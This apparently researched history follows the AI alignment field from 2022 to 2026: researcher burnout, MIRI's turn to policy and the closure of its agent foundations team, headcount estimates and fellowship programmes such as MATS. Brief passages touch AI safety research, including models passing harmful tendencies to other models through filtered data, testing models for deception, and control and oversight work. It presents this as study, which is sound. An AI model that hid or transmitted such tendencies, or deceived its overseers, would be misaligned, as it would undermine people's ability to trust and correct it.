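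The student was upset by the idea that people below some level of ability should leave alignment research. They thought the community treated ability as fixed and easy to measure, but that nobody could judge a researcher's potential with much confidence after one year. They suggested that constant hints that people were not good enough, and never could be, were a major cause of burnout. They had heard that burnout was common among rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but did not know whether it was more common there than elsewhere.

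One alignment researcher was told in 2015 that they were probably not clever enough for the field, although they had been studying mathematics and computing for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Encouragement from others kept them going, and two years later the person who had told them this admitted being wrong. Other readers defended turning some people away. One pointed out that medicine and the armed forces also do this, and that bad alignment research can do harm. A third view was that people differ mostly in how quickly they improve, and that original research gives so little feedback that improving is hard for anyone.

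Some readers thought that beliefs about doom did more of the damage. One described people who believe that the world is about to end and that nothing matters except preventing it, so a day off feels like a betrayal. If they also believe they aren't good enough to help, they can neither rest nor work well. Another reader worried more about unhappy people who forced themselves into research out of obligation than about enthusiastic people with modest talent, who might improve.

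Readers had raised similar concerns in the comments on Yudkowsky's April essay. One said the essay had brought them to tears, asked for guidance on mental health, and guessed that 10% to 40% of AI researchers were suffering badly from such thoughts. They had no data and admitted knowing little about researchers' states of mind. A climate activist replied that their movement had learned to treat burnout as a practical problem, and that its members did not need to be optimistic to keep working.

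Another LessWrong essay in late 2022 went further and compared fear of AI to an addiction. Valentine, who wrote it, thought many readers were using fear of the end of the world to distract themselves from older pain, and that there was basically no point in their working on AI risk until they had dealt with that pain. Ngo replied that people could do good work while still learning to handle their fear. Some readers said the description did not fit them at all, though they still expected AI to kill everyone. One reader said the essay would have been extremely good advice for them in the past, while another felt awful and helpless on reading it.

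Working conditions may contribute to burnout as much as fear does. In a separate discussion of burnout, one commenter said that the people they knew who had burned out had faced heavy pressure with little power or support, or had relied on a community that let them down. Better management and steadier funding could have helped these people even if Yudkowsky was right about AI.

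## How MIRI turned to policy and closed its agent foundations team

In September 2023 Peter Barnett, who had spent a year on Soares's project, was wondering whether to leave technical research for communications and politics. MIRI was already making the same move. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, and in June it closed its agent foundations team. MIRI said publicly that pessimism was one of its reasons. Because it also had money in the bank, the effect of pessimism is easier than usual to separate from that of the funding shortage.

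### Less hope in research, more in persuasion

Malo Bourgon, who had taken over running MIRI from Soares the year before, wrote its January 2024 strategy update. He explained that MIRI had changed its strategy because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and had gained hope that the public and governments would listen. Until recently, he wrote, MIRI had expected more from alignment research than from an international agreement to stop building dangerous AI. The research had made little progress, but MIRI had still favoured it because the obstacles to an agreement were obvious.

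Most of the pessimism about research was old by then. MIRI had reported the failure of its main programme in 2020, and its leaders had published their bleak essays in 2022. It kept the agent foundations team at the same size throughout because it had nothing better to turn to. In July 2022, Soares had dismissed global regulation as infeasible. In MIRI's announcement of the new leadership, he said that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths, but that this had changed somewhat as wider awareness of AI opened up new social and political possibilities.

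ChatGPT contributed to both causes. According to MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter* (2024), the chatbot reportedly gained 100 million users within two months of its release. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind it, impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. They now thought it more plausible that developers could build an AI able to destroy the world with few or no further algorithmic advances, which would leave less time for research. But the same models made the danger easier to explain. Gretta Duleba, MIRI's new communications manager, observed that talk of AGI no longer felt like science fiction to ordinary people once they could try GPT-4.

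In a March 2023 article in *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team later reported that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. Yudkowsky had also written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Duleba, who helped edit the draft, later called that wording a mistake because MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it.

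Even so, Duleba said that seven months of media appearances and polling had shown that the public was far more receptive than MIRI had expected. MIRI had been judging everyone by people in the technology industry, who tended to dismiss the arguments. She had heard that the prevailing view at MIRI had long been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people and speed up its development. Habryka had raised much the same fear when he objected to buying time.

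Experts and politicians were also paying attention. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum on the worst risks from AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

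None of these events produced a law or a treaty, and Bourgon did not expect much from them. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to do so. The essays of 2022 had made research look less likely to succeed, but without the events of 2023 there would have been little reason to rank policy above it.

### New priorities and a printed dissent

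MIRI's top priority was now an agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious users. Communications came next, mainly to support the policy work, and research came last. In case governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI also asked for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy repeated this request and named policymakers as the main audience.

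The off switch closely resembled the "stop button" that Larsen's Center for AI Policy had proposed the previous August. MIRI gave the centre technical advice instead of starting its own lobbying arm, because US law limits how much a charity like MIRI can spend on influencing legislation.

Bourgon also published the results of MIRI's autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers. Their median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6 years. One answer of 52 years raised the mean, and most answers were under ten. Someone who expects AGI in about 2032 has little use for research that needs several decades, but also has little time to negotiate and enforce a treaty. A short deadline therefore favors policy over research only if governments can act faster than researchers can solve the problem.

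Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the new order of priorities, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote. She accepted that MIRI could help with communications and policy in the short term, but she thought its comparative advantage in the longer term was research and that it should hire more people to do experiments. She wanted much of this research to support regulation, for example by working out how to write safety standards based on measurements. She also thought MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for that purpose.

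Thiergart doubted that governments would pass substantial regulation within one to three years. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building consensus among academics, and thought technical evidence would do this better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Some outsiders later made a similar case, and one warned that if MIRI lost the respect of technical people, many AI researchers would respond to an American ban by moving to a country that still wanted them. Another replied that policymakers new to the subject had different questions from the experts, and that MIRI should answer the policymakers' questions first.

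MIRI adopted part of Thiergart's proposal. In February 2024 she founded its technical governance team, which studies how regulation of advanced AI could work in practice. Barnett was the only other member at first, and the job let him work on policy while still using his technical training. He also wrote a report with Jeremy Gillen, another member of Soares's project, arguing that training powerful AI would by default lead to catastrophe unless researchers made fundamental advances. MIRI now lists Thiergart as the team's former research lead.

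### The end of the agent foundations team

The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. It included Scott Garrabrant, who had proposed Cartesian frames, and Abram Demski, another long-standing researcher on embedded agency. According to MIRI's newsletter that month, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced they grew increasingly pessimistic about whether this type of work would yield significant results in time.

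MIRI closed the team because it expected the research to take too long, not because it had concluded that the theory was wrong or worthless. Soares had guessed in 2022 that such research would need a century at its recent pace, and half of the researchers MIRI polled now expected AGI within nine years. The newsletter praised the team for a true attempt at one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces, and a MIRI employee later described it, in a personal capacity, as a "slam dunk at the time".

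MIRI's way of funding research also made the team dependent on a few people's opinions. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical work was promising, so in 2023 the board was giving each of them a separate research budget, in addition to the research that MIRI funded as a whole. Once Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in agent foundations, few other people at MIRI could keep the team going.

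MIRI's leaders also considered asking the team to work on something else, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, which meant MIRI would handle the group's money and legal affairs while donors funded it separately. The newsletter said only that parting ways had seemed to make the most sense.

That August, Demski described the effect on his work in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). The decision and the search for a new job had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had by then been out of work for more than a month and had not secured a grant. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly, but one reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level to earn a salary. He later added a $500 level, and someone promptly signed up.

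People inside and outside MIRI had told Demski that he should carry on with roughly the same research, and he mostly intended to, but he wanted to work more openly. MIRI's secrecy had left him somewhat burned out, and he thought it had slowed the research by cutting it off from outside comment. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it had never been clear to him what would happen. Kwa had complained about the same secrecy after his year with Soares.

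### When an agent can trust its successor

Demski's main programme, on "tiling agents", is about the conditions under which an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve certain properties, such as the ones that make it safe. The successor could differ in almost every other way and still count as a success.

Suppose developers have built an AI that reliably accepts correction, and it is about to design a more capable version of itself. It cannot check the new version by predicting each of its decisions, because if it could, it would already be as capable as the new version. It has to trust the new version on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. Demski regards this as the central difficulty, and he thinks an agent needs justified trust in itself to avoid harmful changes to its own design.

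Even a simple mathematical version of the problem runs into Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble with the banknotes. An agent that acts only when it can prove the action is safe might consider building a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. It could approve the successor by proving that anything the successor proves is true. But that means proving "if P has a proof, then P" for every sentence P, and by Löb's theorem the agent could then prove every sentence, including false ones.

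A consistent agent therefore cannot give its successor this blanket approval. It may be able to approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before, which doesn't help an agent that is supposed to improve. Tiling researchers look for other conditions that justify trusting a successor.

People who build an AI more capable than themselves are in a similar position to the agent. Demski gives this as the second motivation for his work, since a theory of when one intelligence can trust another might tell us when we can justifiably trust an AI. He still thinks the bottleneck in AI safety is confusion about basic concepts, including human values. Nobody has shown that a theorem about idealised agents would apply to a large neural network.

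### What a pause would be for

When MIRI announced that the team was leaving, one reader asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would stop supporting the research that a pause is supposed to make time for. Another argued more generally that an extra year gains very little if nobody does useful alignment research in it, so people should try to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress during it. Larsen and colleagues had relied on the same idea when they argued for buying time.

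A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. Its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it themselves, although the employee was glad the work existed. MIRI's main aims were now to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's general understanding of the situation, in case this helped someone think of a better plan. It was also open to alignment projects that would be valuable only if a pause happened.

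Yudkowsky and Soares had a more unusual plan for the time, which was to find ways to make people more intelligent, for example by running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, and then leave alignment to these smarter people. They believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its present level of ability. The reader who had raised the objection knew about this plan and pointed out that the smarter people would still benefit from as much earlier research as possible.

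Copying brains raises the same timing question as agent foundations. After the January announcement, one reader suggested that if a pause might be short or fragile, the researchers who would use it should start training before it began. Another thought that copying brains was many decades away, whereas very dangerous AI might arrive in a few years. The argument for preparing early seems stronger for agent foundations, because the field already had experienced researchers who would be hard to replace if they left. The employee did not address this risk in their reply, except to imply that someone else could pay the researchers.

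Some people thought the researchers would be better off outside MIRI. One had drafted an open letter against the closure but dropped it after talking to the team. This person concluded that an independent organisation could raise its own money and choose its own research, instead of depending on one that had no hope for the work. Others expected that donors who disliked MIRI's politics might fund the researchers once they had separated from MIRI.

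The new home did not work out as they had hoped. A network called AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former members of the team but received only relatively small amounts. Individuals still had to apply for grants separately, and Linch and Wentworth had reported that there was too little money for people working alone.

### Whether money forced the decision

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, while it was receiving unusually large donations, so a shortage of money was probably not the reason. Its spending was highest in 2020, at $7.7 million, and lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million. In a late 2024 review of its finances, MIRI said it had not needed to raise money for some time because of major support in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research ambitions. Some of the money came from cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Top Contributors*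 credits Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, with $5.4 million over the years.

MIRI could also have afforded to keep the team in 2024, but it chose to spend its money on policy. It projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year and end it with $16 million in reserve, enough for almost three years at that rate. Allowing for planned growth, it counted the reserve as slightly more than two years' spending, which met its target. It was hiring for communications and wanted to expand the technical governance team to between five and eight people by the end of the year.

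MIRI turned down fiscal sponsorship of the team, which is further evidence against a financial explanation. Other donors would have paid for the team, so MIRI could have kept it while spending little of its own reserves. Sponsorship may have had other drawbacks, such as the time needed to administer an independent group, but they would not have threatened MIRI's survival.

In late 2024, MIRI did not know whether donors would prefer its policy work, which weakens the case that it turned to policy to attract them. It thought its new message might be easier to fund because it was simpler and less technical, but it did not know how many of those who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would pay for communications and policy. It said it would have to change its plans drastically if fundraising turned out to be harder.

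Pessimism and the new political opportunities therefore explain MIRI's decision much better than lack of money does. Money did matter a great deal for the theorists who left, because the shortage of small grants made it hard for them to continue their research elsewhere after MIRI's leaders had lost faith in it.

### The book and the campaign for a halt

By the end of 2025, MIRI said it had focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and was now working to raise an alarm about the race to superintelligent AI (MIRI, 2025). It still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research. Its communications team had grown to about seven full-time people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and had spent much of the year on their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

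The book came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In an anniversary post with the same title, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's LessWrong username) and Sabien (2026) recalled that the book's admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and that Congressman Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to judge the effect with confidence.

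Reviewers questioned the argument. Kraus (2025) titled a review for Lawfare *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Clara Collier complained in *Asterisk* that MIRI's conclusions had not changed at all since Yudkowsky's essays of 2008, although the technology had changed completely. A MIRI employee replied that the conclusions had never depended on a particular kind of AI, and that trained systems are even harder to make safe than hand-written ones. To a critic, this showed that AI might be unsafe but not that it would kill everyone, which requires specific assumptions about how the technology works. MIRI's view of the underlying problem had changed little since 2020, though its strategy had changed a great deal.

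The technical governance team worked on what governments would have to do if they were persuaded. It compared four ways the world could respond to the approach of superhuman AI and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, then set out a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using safe current AI. The team next planned to work out details such as how to verify what computer chips are being used for and which laws would be needed. In late 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Scher spoke to scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General.

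This work cost more than MIRI was raising. MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025 and to have $10 million left at the end of the year. Its central estimate for the 2026 budget was $8 million, so it needed another $6 million to have two years' spending in reserve. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million, with $1.8 million from individual donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 350 donors contributed, 195 of them for the first time.

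Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million. MIRI said that the donations had roughly tripled its reserves and would let it hire with much more confidence. In 2024 it had worried that donors might not support its move into policy, but that worry proved unfounded, at least for the next few years. It is unclear whether the same donors would have paid for agent foundations.

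MIRI used the money to try new ways of reaching people. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become interested in the risk of extinction. The governance team published six more papers, and translators were working on further editions of the book. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and MIRI urged supporters to ask their political representatives to back an international halt. By the autumn MIRI could also cite calls for a possible slowdown from AI company heads and more than a thousand employees.

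MIRI had still not obtained the agreement it wanted. At a forum on AI in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said that the US Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. Soares remained pessimistic. In October he gave better than even odds that humanity has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence with the agency Don't Panic, and planned to show its film in cinemas and put up advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the attempt but doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. rcc argued that the film did not define superintelligence or explain why it would lead to extinction, so viewers would come away agreeing only that extinction is bad. Another user thought this was fine, because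 plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill people.

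## Newcomers, training programmes and the make-up of the field by 2026

MIRI is one small organisation, so its turn to policy is weak evidence of how the rest of the field changed. The most detailed headcounts come from Stephen McAleese, who made the 2022 estimate of 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers and a new one three years later. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that in September 2025 the field had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, which includes governance, advocacy and forecasting.

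On these figures, the technical share fell from 75% to 55% in the three years after the pessimists' essays. Counting only the same organisations in both years removes most of that fall.

### How McAleese counted

As in 2022, McAleese listed organisations and estimated each one's safety staff from its website and publications. He found the organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool, and called each final figure an intuitive guess. For large companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic, he also used their research agendas and papers to estimate the numbers.

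Readers soon found errors. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said the group had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in McAleese's table. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where McAleese had 30. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which he had counted as 25 non-technical FTEs, said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI. The three corrections together would raise the technical share in 2025 by less than two percentage points.

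The Berkeley researcher's more serious objection was that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not people working on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without using that label or joining such an organisation, and the technical list included few Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that he was using his count as a proxy for the number of people working on AI safety.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimate of how many people did technical safety research in 2016 had risen from fewer than 50, when he estimated it in 2022, to over 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years, his 2025 count might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that his new method also inflated the early years because it gives every organisation its present size from its founding.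 For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started.

He also corrected a duplicate entry for Apart Research, a group that runs research competitions. The first version listed it twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. The corrected version lists it once, with 30, and the technical total for 2025 is 604 instead of 620. The published non-technical table adds up to 489.

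### How much of the shift survives a recount

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the 2022 count, left out thirteen non-technical organisations that already existed, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society. These thirteen account for 128 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in the 2025 table, or about a quarter. Some of them study AI's effects on society in general, and a stricter definition of AI safety would exclude part of their staff in both years.

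One remedy is to estimate the 2022 workforce from the 2025 tables by adding up the FTEs at every organisation founded by the end of 2022. This gives 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, a technical share of 57%. By this measure, the balance between technical and non-technical staff hardly changed from 2022 to 2025.

But the rebuilt figure leaves out any growth within existing organisations, because the tables list only one size for each. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for instance, had 10 people in the 2022 count and 40 in the 2025 count, but the rebuild uses 40 for both years. The 12 non-technical organisations that McAleese named in 2022 grew from 76 FTEs to 166. The 21 technical ones grew from 197 to only about 220, partly because three of them had closed or stopped doing technical research.

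A better estimate uses the 2022 sizes for organisations McAleese counted that year and the 2025 sizes for those he missed. It has to leave out the 80 independent researchers, students and trainees in his 2022 technical total, because the 2025 tables have no comparable entry.

| Method for 2022 | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 300 | 100 | 75% |
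| 2025 sizes for all organisations | 386 | 294 | 57% |
| 2022 sizes where available | 340 | 204 | 62.5% |
| *For comparison, 2025* | *604* | *489* | *55%* |

On the third method, the technical share fell by about seven percentage points, roughly a third of the fall in the published figures. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the organisations McAleese missed were probably smaller in 2022 than in 2025, and he may have counted some non-technical groups more generously the second time. For example, his count for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 FTEs to 25, and a staff member there thought the higher figure was far too high.

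Governments account for a good part of the rest. Non-technical organisations founded after 2022 had 195 FTEs in 2025, and 85 of these worked for the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. Excluding these three bodies, including the British institute's 50 technical staff, raises the technical share in 2025 to 58%. The European office helps enforce a law that the EU first proposed in 2021, a year before Yudkowsky's essays. Pessimism among alignment researchers may have influenced who applied for these jobs, but is unlikely to be why they existed.

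### Growth without anyone moving

By the third method's count, the field doubled from 544 FTEs to 1,093, with technical work gaining 264 and non-technical work 285. The technical share would have fallen even if every technical researcher from 2022 had stayed in technical work, because slightly more than half of the growth was non-technical. Without any growth, the same change would have required about 40 people to switch from technical to non-technical work.

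Larsen and his co-authors had wanted about 90 technical researchers to switch to buying time. The headcounts don't show how many did, because they record where people work but not where they worked before. Technical research still grew by more than three quarters in three years, and its largest identifiable categories were interpretability and work on the safety of language models.

Agent foundations is the exception. Its share of technical FTEs fell from 4.4% (17 of 386) in 2022 to 1.3% (8 of 604) in 2025. Three organisations in the 2025 table were working on it by 2022, MIRI with 10 FTEs, Dovetail Research with 5 and CORAL with 2. By 2025 MIRI's research team had gone and Orthogonal, a one-person organisation, had appeared.

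MIRI's decision therefore accounts for all of the job losses but only about half of the fall in agent foundations' share of technical work. If MIRI had kept its ten researchers, that share would still have dropped to 2.9%, because almost everything else grew much faster. Including the four theorists at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, whom McAleese put in a separate category, changes the figures to 5.4% and 2.0%.

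The number of people doing theory probably fell less than the number of theory jobs. These figures leave out Wentworth, whom McAleese listed as an independent researcher in 2022, and Demski would have dropped out of them when he left MIRI, even though he meant to continue the same research. Nobody appears to have counted the independent theorists, and a dozen of them would more than double the 2025 total.

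MIRI reappears in the non-technical table as an advocacy organisation with 5 FTEs. That figure is too low, since MIRI's communications team alone had about seven people by the end of 2025.

### What MATS offered newcomers

Most of the people who changed the field's make-up were newcomers, so it matters how they chose what to work on. Many entered through fellowships, of which MATS is the best documented. Its cohorts grew from about 31 fellows in summer 2022 to 60 in summer 2023 and 77 in winter 2024–25. Getting in became much harder. In winter 2023–24, 429 people applied for 63 places. In summer 2026, about 2,200 applied and about 120 received offers, according to an analysis of the selection process by MATS (2026).

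Fellows work in their mentor's field, which limits their choice of topic. For the winter of 2024–25, MATS recruited twelve advisers from research organisations, AI companies, policy groups and funders to rate 87 researchers who had offered to be mentors. MATS accepted most of those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some lower-rated ones in neglected subjects. The mentors then chose the fellows, so a newcomer's first project depended on what senior people in the field thought was promising and had time to supervise.

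After its summer 2023 programme, MATS said it focused mainly on "prosaic" alignment, meaning research on the kinds of AI that developers already build. It expected the most from projects that often "touch reality". It also backed agent foundations and other speculative work, mainly for its "exploration value", the chance that it would open up a new approach.

The organisers of MATS knew that favouring one style of research could accidentally change the field's make-up. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues pointed out that the programme had about 60 fellows, a large number compared with the field's roughly 500 technical researchers. That winter, 52% of the fellows' final presentations featured interpretability. The organisers decided that this was too much and planned to recruit more widely, including in governance.

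A year later, interpretability mentors supervised 23% of the fellows. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but that alone can't explain such a large change. The winter 2024–25 figures show where the selection happened.

| Research track | Offered to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
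| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 8 |

More people offered to supervise interpretability than any other subject, but MATS accepted fewer than a third of them. It accepted well over half of those who offered to supervise work on testing models or on overseeing and controlling them. The typical fellow's subject therefore changed from one winter to the next because the organisers and their advisers wanted a different balance. Nothing suggests that the fellows had become more or less hopeful about alignment.

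Theory kept a small place in the training programmes. The agency track covers mathematical models of agents and how to align them, but agent foundations is only one part of it, alongside cooperation between AI systems and how an AI could learn human values. One of the twelve advisers worked on agent foundations. In 2026 MATS still offered a theory track, done largely with pen and paper, that included agent foundations and formal models of trust. The track required serious mathematical maturity and patience for problems where part of the work is finding the right formal definition, which Kwa had found difficult during his year at MIRI.

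MATS also selected for programming ability. In the winter of 2023–24 it paid for some applicants to take a general coding test, and 40% of those it accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. The 2026 analysis found that across three cohorts the test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors rated the fellows afterwards. The ratings are a somewhat limited check on the test, because nearly everyone who gets in is already a good programmer and there are few weak ones to compare them with.

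For the experimental track in summer 2026, MATS (2026) gave research skills half the weight in an applicant's score, engineering 28% and mathematics 7%. Research experience in a distant subject counted 60% as much as experience in the project's subject. Applicants had good reason to learn to run experiments on language models, whatever problem they thought was most important.

### Why so few fellows chose governance

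Only 10% of the fellows in winter 2024–25 worked on governance, although nearly half of the field's staff were non-technical by the following autumn. If newcomers had simply followed the arguments for buying time, we would expect many more of them to work on governance.

This is partly because MATS found few people to teach them. It approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested in mentoring. For the 2024 programmes it asked 25 and received seven more expressions of interest. Other fellowships were already using many of the available mentors, and some governance researchers may not have wanted to be associated with a Berkeley programme that had "alignment" in its name.

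Wasil, who had co-written the post on buying time, asked MATS in 2024 whether technical research was the best focus and why so many fellows preferred AI companies to policy work. The MATS respondent guessed that companies offer better pay and working conditions, and that people with technical training tend to want technical jobs. The respondent also suggested that people drawn to AI safety often want to take responsibility for solving the problem themselves, and may see policy work as handing it to somebody else. The respondent had often heard people in the community disparage strategies that mainly buy time.

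This is one person's impression, but that person had talked to a great many newcomers. It suggests that many technical people still ranked delay below research a year and a half after Larsen and his colleagues made their case. Another reader of the exchange thought the pool MATS drew on was already heavily skewed towards people who would work at AI companies, especially since funders had come to favour the kind of research those companies can do.

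### Where the graduates went

In 2024 MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, up to summer 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in controlling AI, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and just over 1% worked on making AI more capable. The response rate was 46%, and people who had left the field had less reason to reply. Counting only researchers at organisations can miss the large share who work independently.

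MATS published some of the answers about plans. One person had moved into AI policy in the US government, and another was considering governance because it lacked people with technical knowledge. A third had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short grants too stressful and had begun to doubt that they would make a difference. These people mentioned opportunity, skills and insecure funding, and none said they had given up on alignment as a problem.

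Another respondent saw the choice between experiments and theory only as a question of which should come first. This person was trying to work out how to break neural networks down into understandable parts. They hoped that success would allow work on interpretability to start properly, followed by agent foundations and then alignment. In a table of research topics, they count as having chosen experiments, even though they hoped their work would also lead to theory.

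MATS also drew in outsiders and redirected people who were already heading into alignment research. One respondent said that without the programme they would probably have done some agent foundations work later. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research at all, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Among fellows in the winter of 2023–24, 24% said that without MATS they would most likely have been doing alignment research on their own, 13% doing it with a mentor, and 21% working at an ordinary technology company.

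By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. Taken literally, that is around 350 people, nearly a third of McAleese's total for the whole field. About 10% had helped found new organisations, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A separate alumni survey from 2025 is less useful, because mostly successful alumni responded and its published summary is inconsistent. The table shows at least 83% of respondents in every cohort working at AI safety organisations, but the text gives the range as 50% to 80% or more.

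### Separate routes into research and policy

ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge, England, accepts people for technical and governance research. It gives each fellow a good deal of control over a specific research problem. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, more than 200 people have taken part and gone on to companies, universities and governments.

For many of them, ERA was an early step. In an analysis of 647 people from nine fellowships, 17 of 84 ERA alumni did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 15 of 218 from MATS. People who attended more than one programme rarely switched from one kind of work to the other. Thirteen had attended both ERA and the Centre for the Governance of AI's fellowship, and another thirteen had attended both MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme. Only four had attended both MATS and Talos, which prepares people for European AI policy.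 People seem to stay with the kind of work they start in, at least during training, so a programme's choice of mentors can have lasting effects.

AI companies also train newcomers, and their projects show why experiments are attractive. Fellows at Anthropic studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the sequences never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies also passed between models, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only when both models came from the same original one. A newcomer could take part in this work within months and see clearly whether it had succeeded, while Soares's team at MIRI had gone a year without a comparable result.

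### More graduates than places

An April 2026 review of hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year, mostly in technical subjects. That is more than three times the number of technical staff McAleese had found seven months earlier. The same review identified 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy and included a rough guess that they produced several hundred graduates a year. If these figures are even roughly right, technical research made up a much larger share of training than of employment in 2026.

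The field could not absorb all the newcomers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they hired people who needed little help and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. Some had money for new posts but nobody to manage the new hires. Candidates for governance jobs most often lacked first-hand experience of how government works, which they could not get from reading.

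Technical employers mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research programme. Fellowships had become good at producing these people, though critics of the field have since argued that such training steers trainees towards the easier problems. A majority of the technical organisations expected to place more value within two years on people who could create new lines of research, because AI would do more of the routine experimental work. MATS thought training people to create new lines of research might already be more valuable to the field than adding staff to existing research programmes. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year, and for the autumn it added a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building (MATS, 2026).

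## Results since 2024 and the dispute over abandoning theory

Wentworth (2024) complained in *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December, that the whole field, not only its training programmes, favoured easy problems. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thought they chose problems they could make progress on over problems that might decide whether humanity survives. For several years he had hoped that the field would settle on common methods and speed up, but he now thought it had settled on the wrong ones.

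He did not try to prove this. He referred doubters to earlier essays, including Soares's 2022 review of the field's plans, and focused on explaining how such a failure could happen.

### How a field could drift towards easy problems

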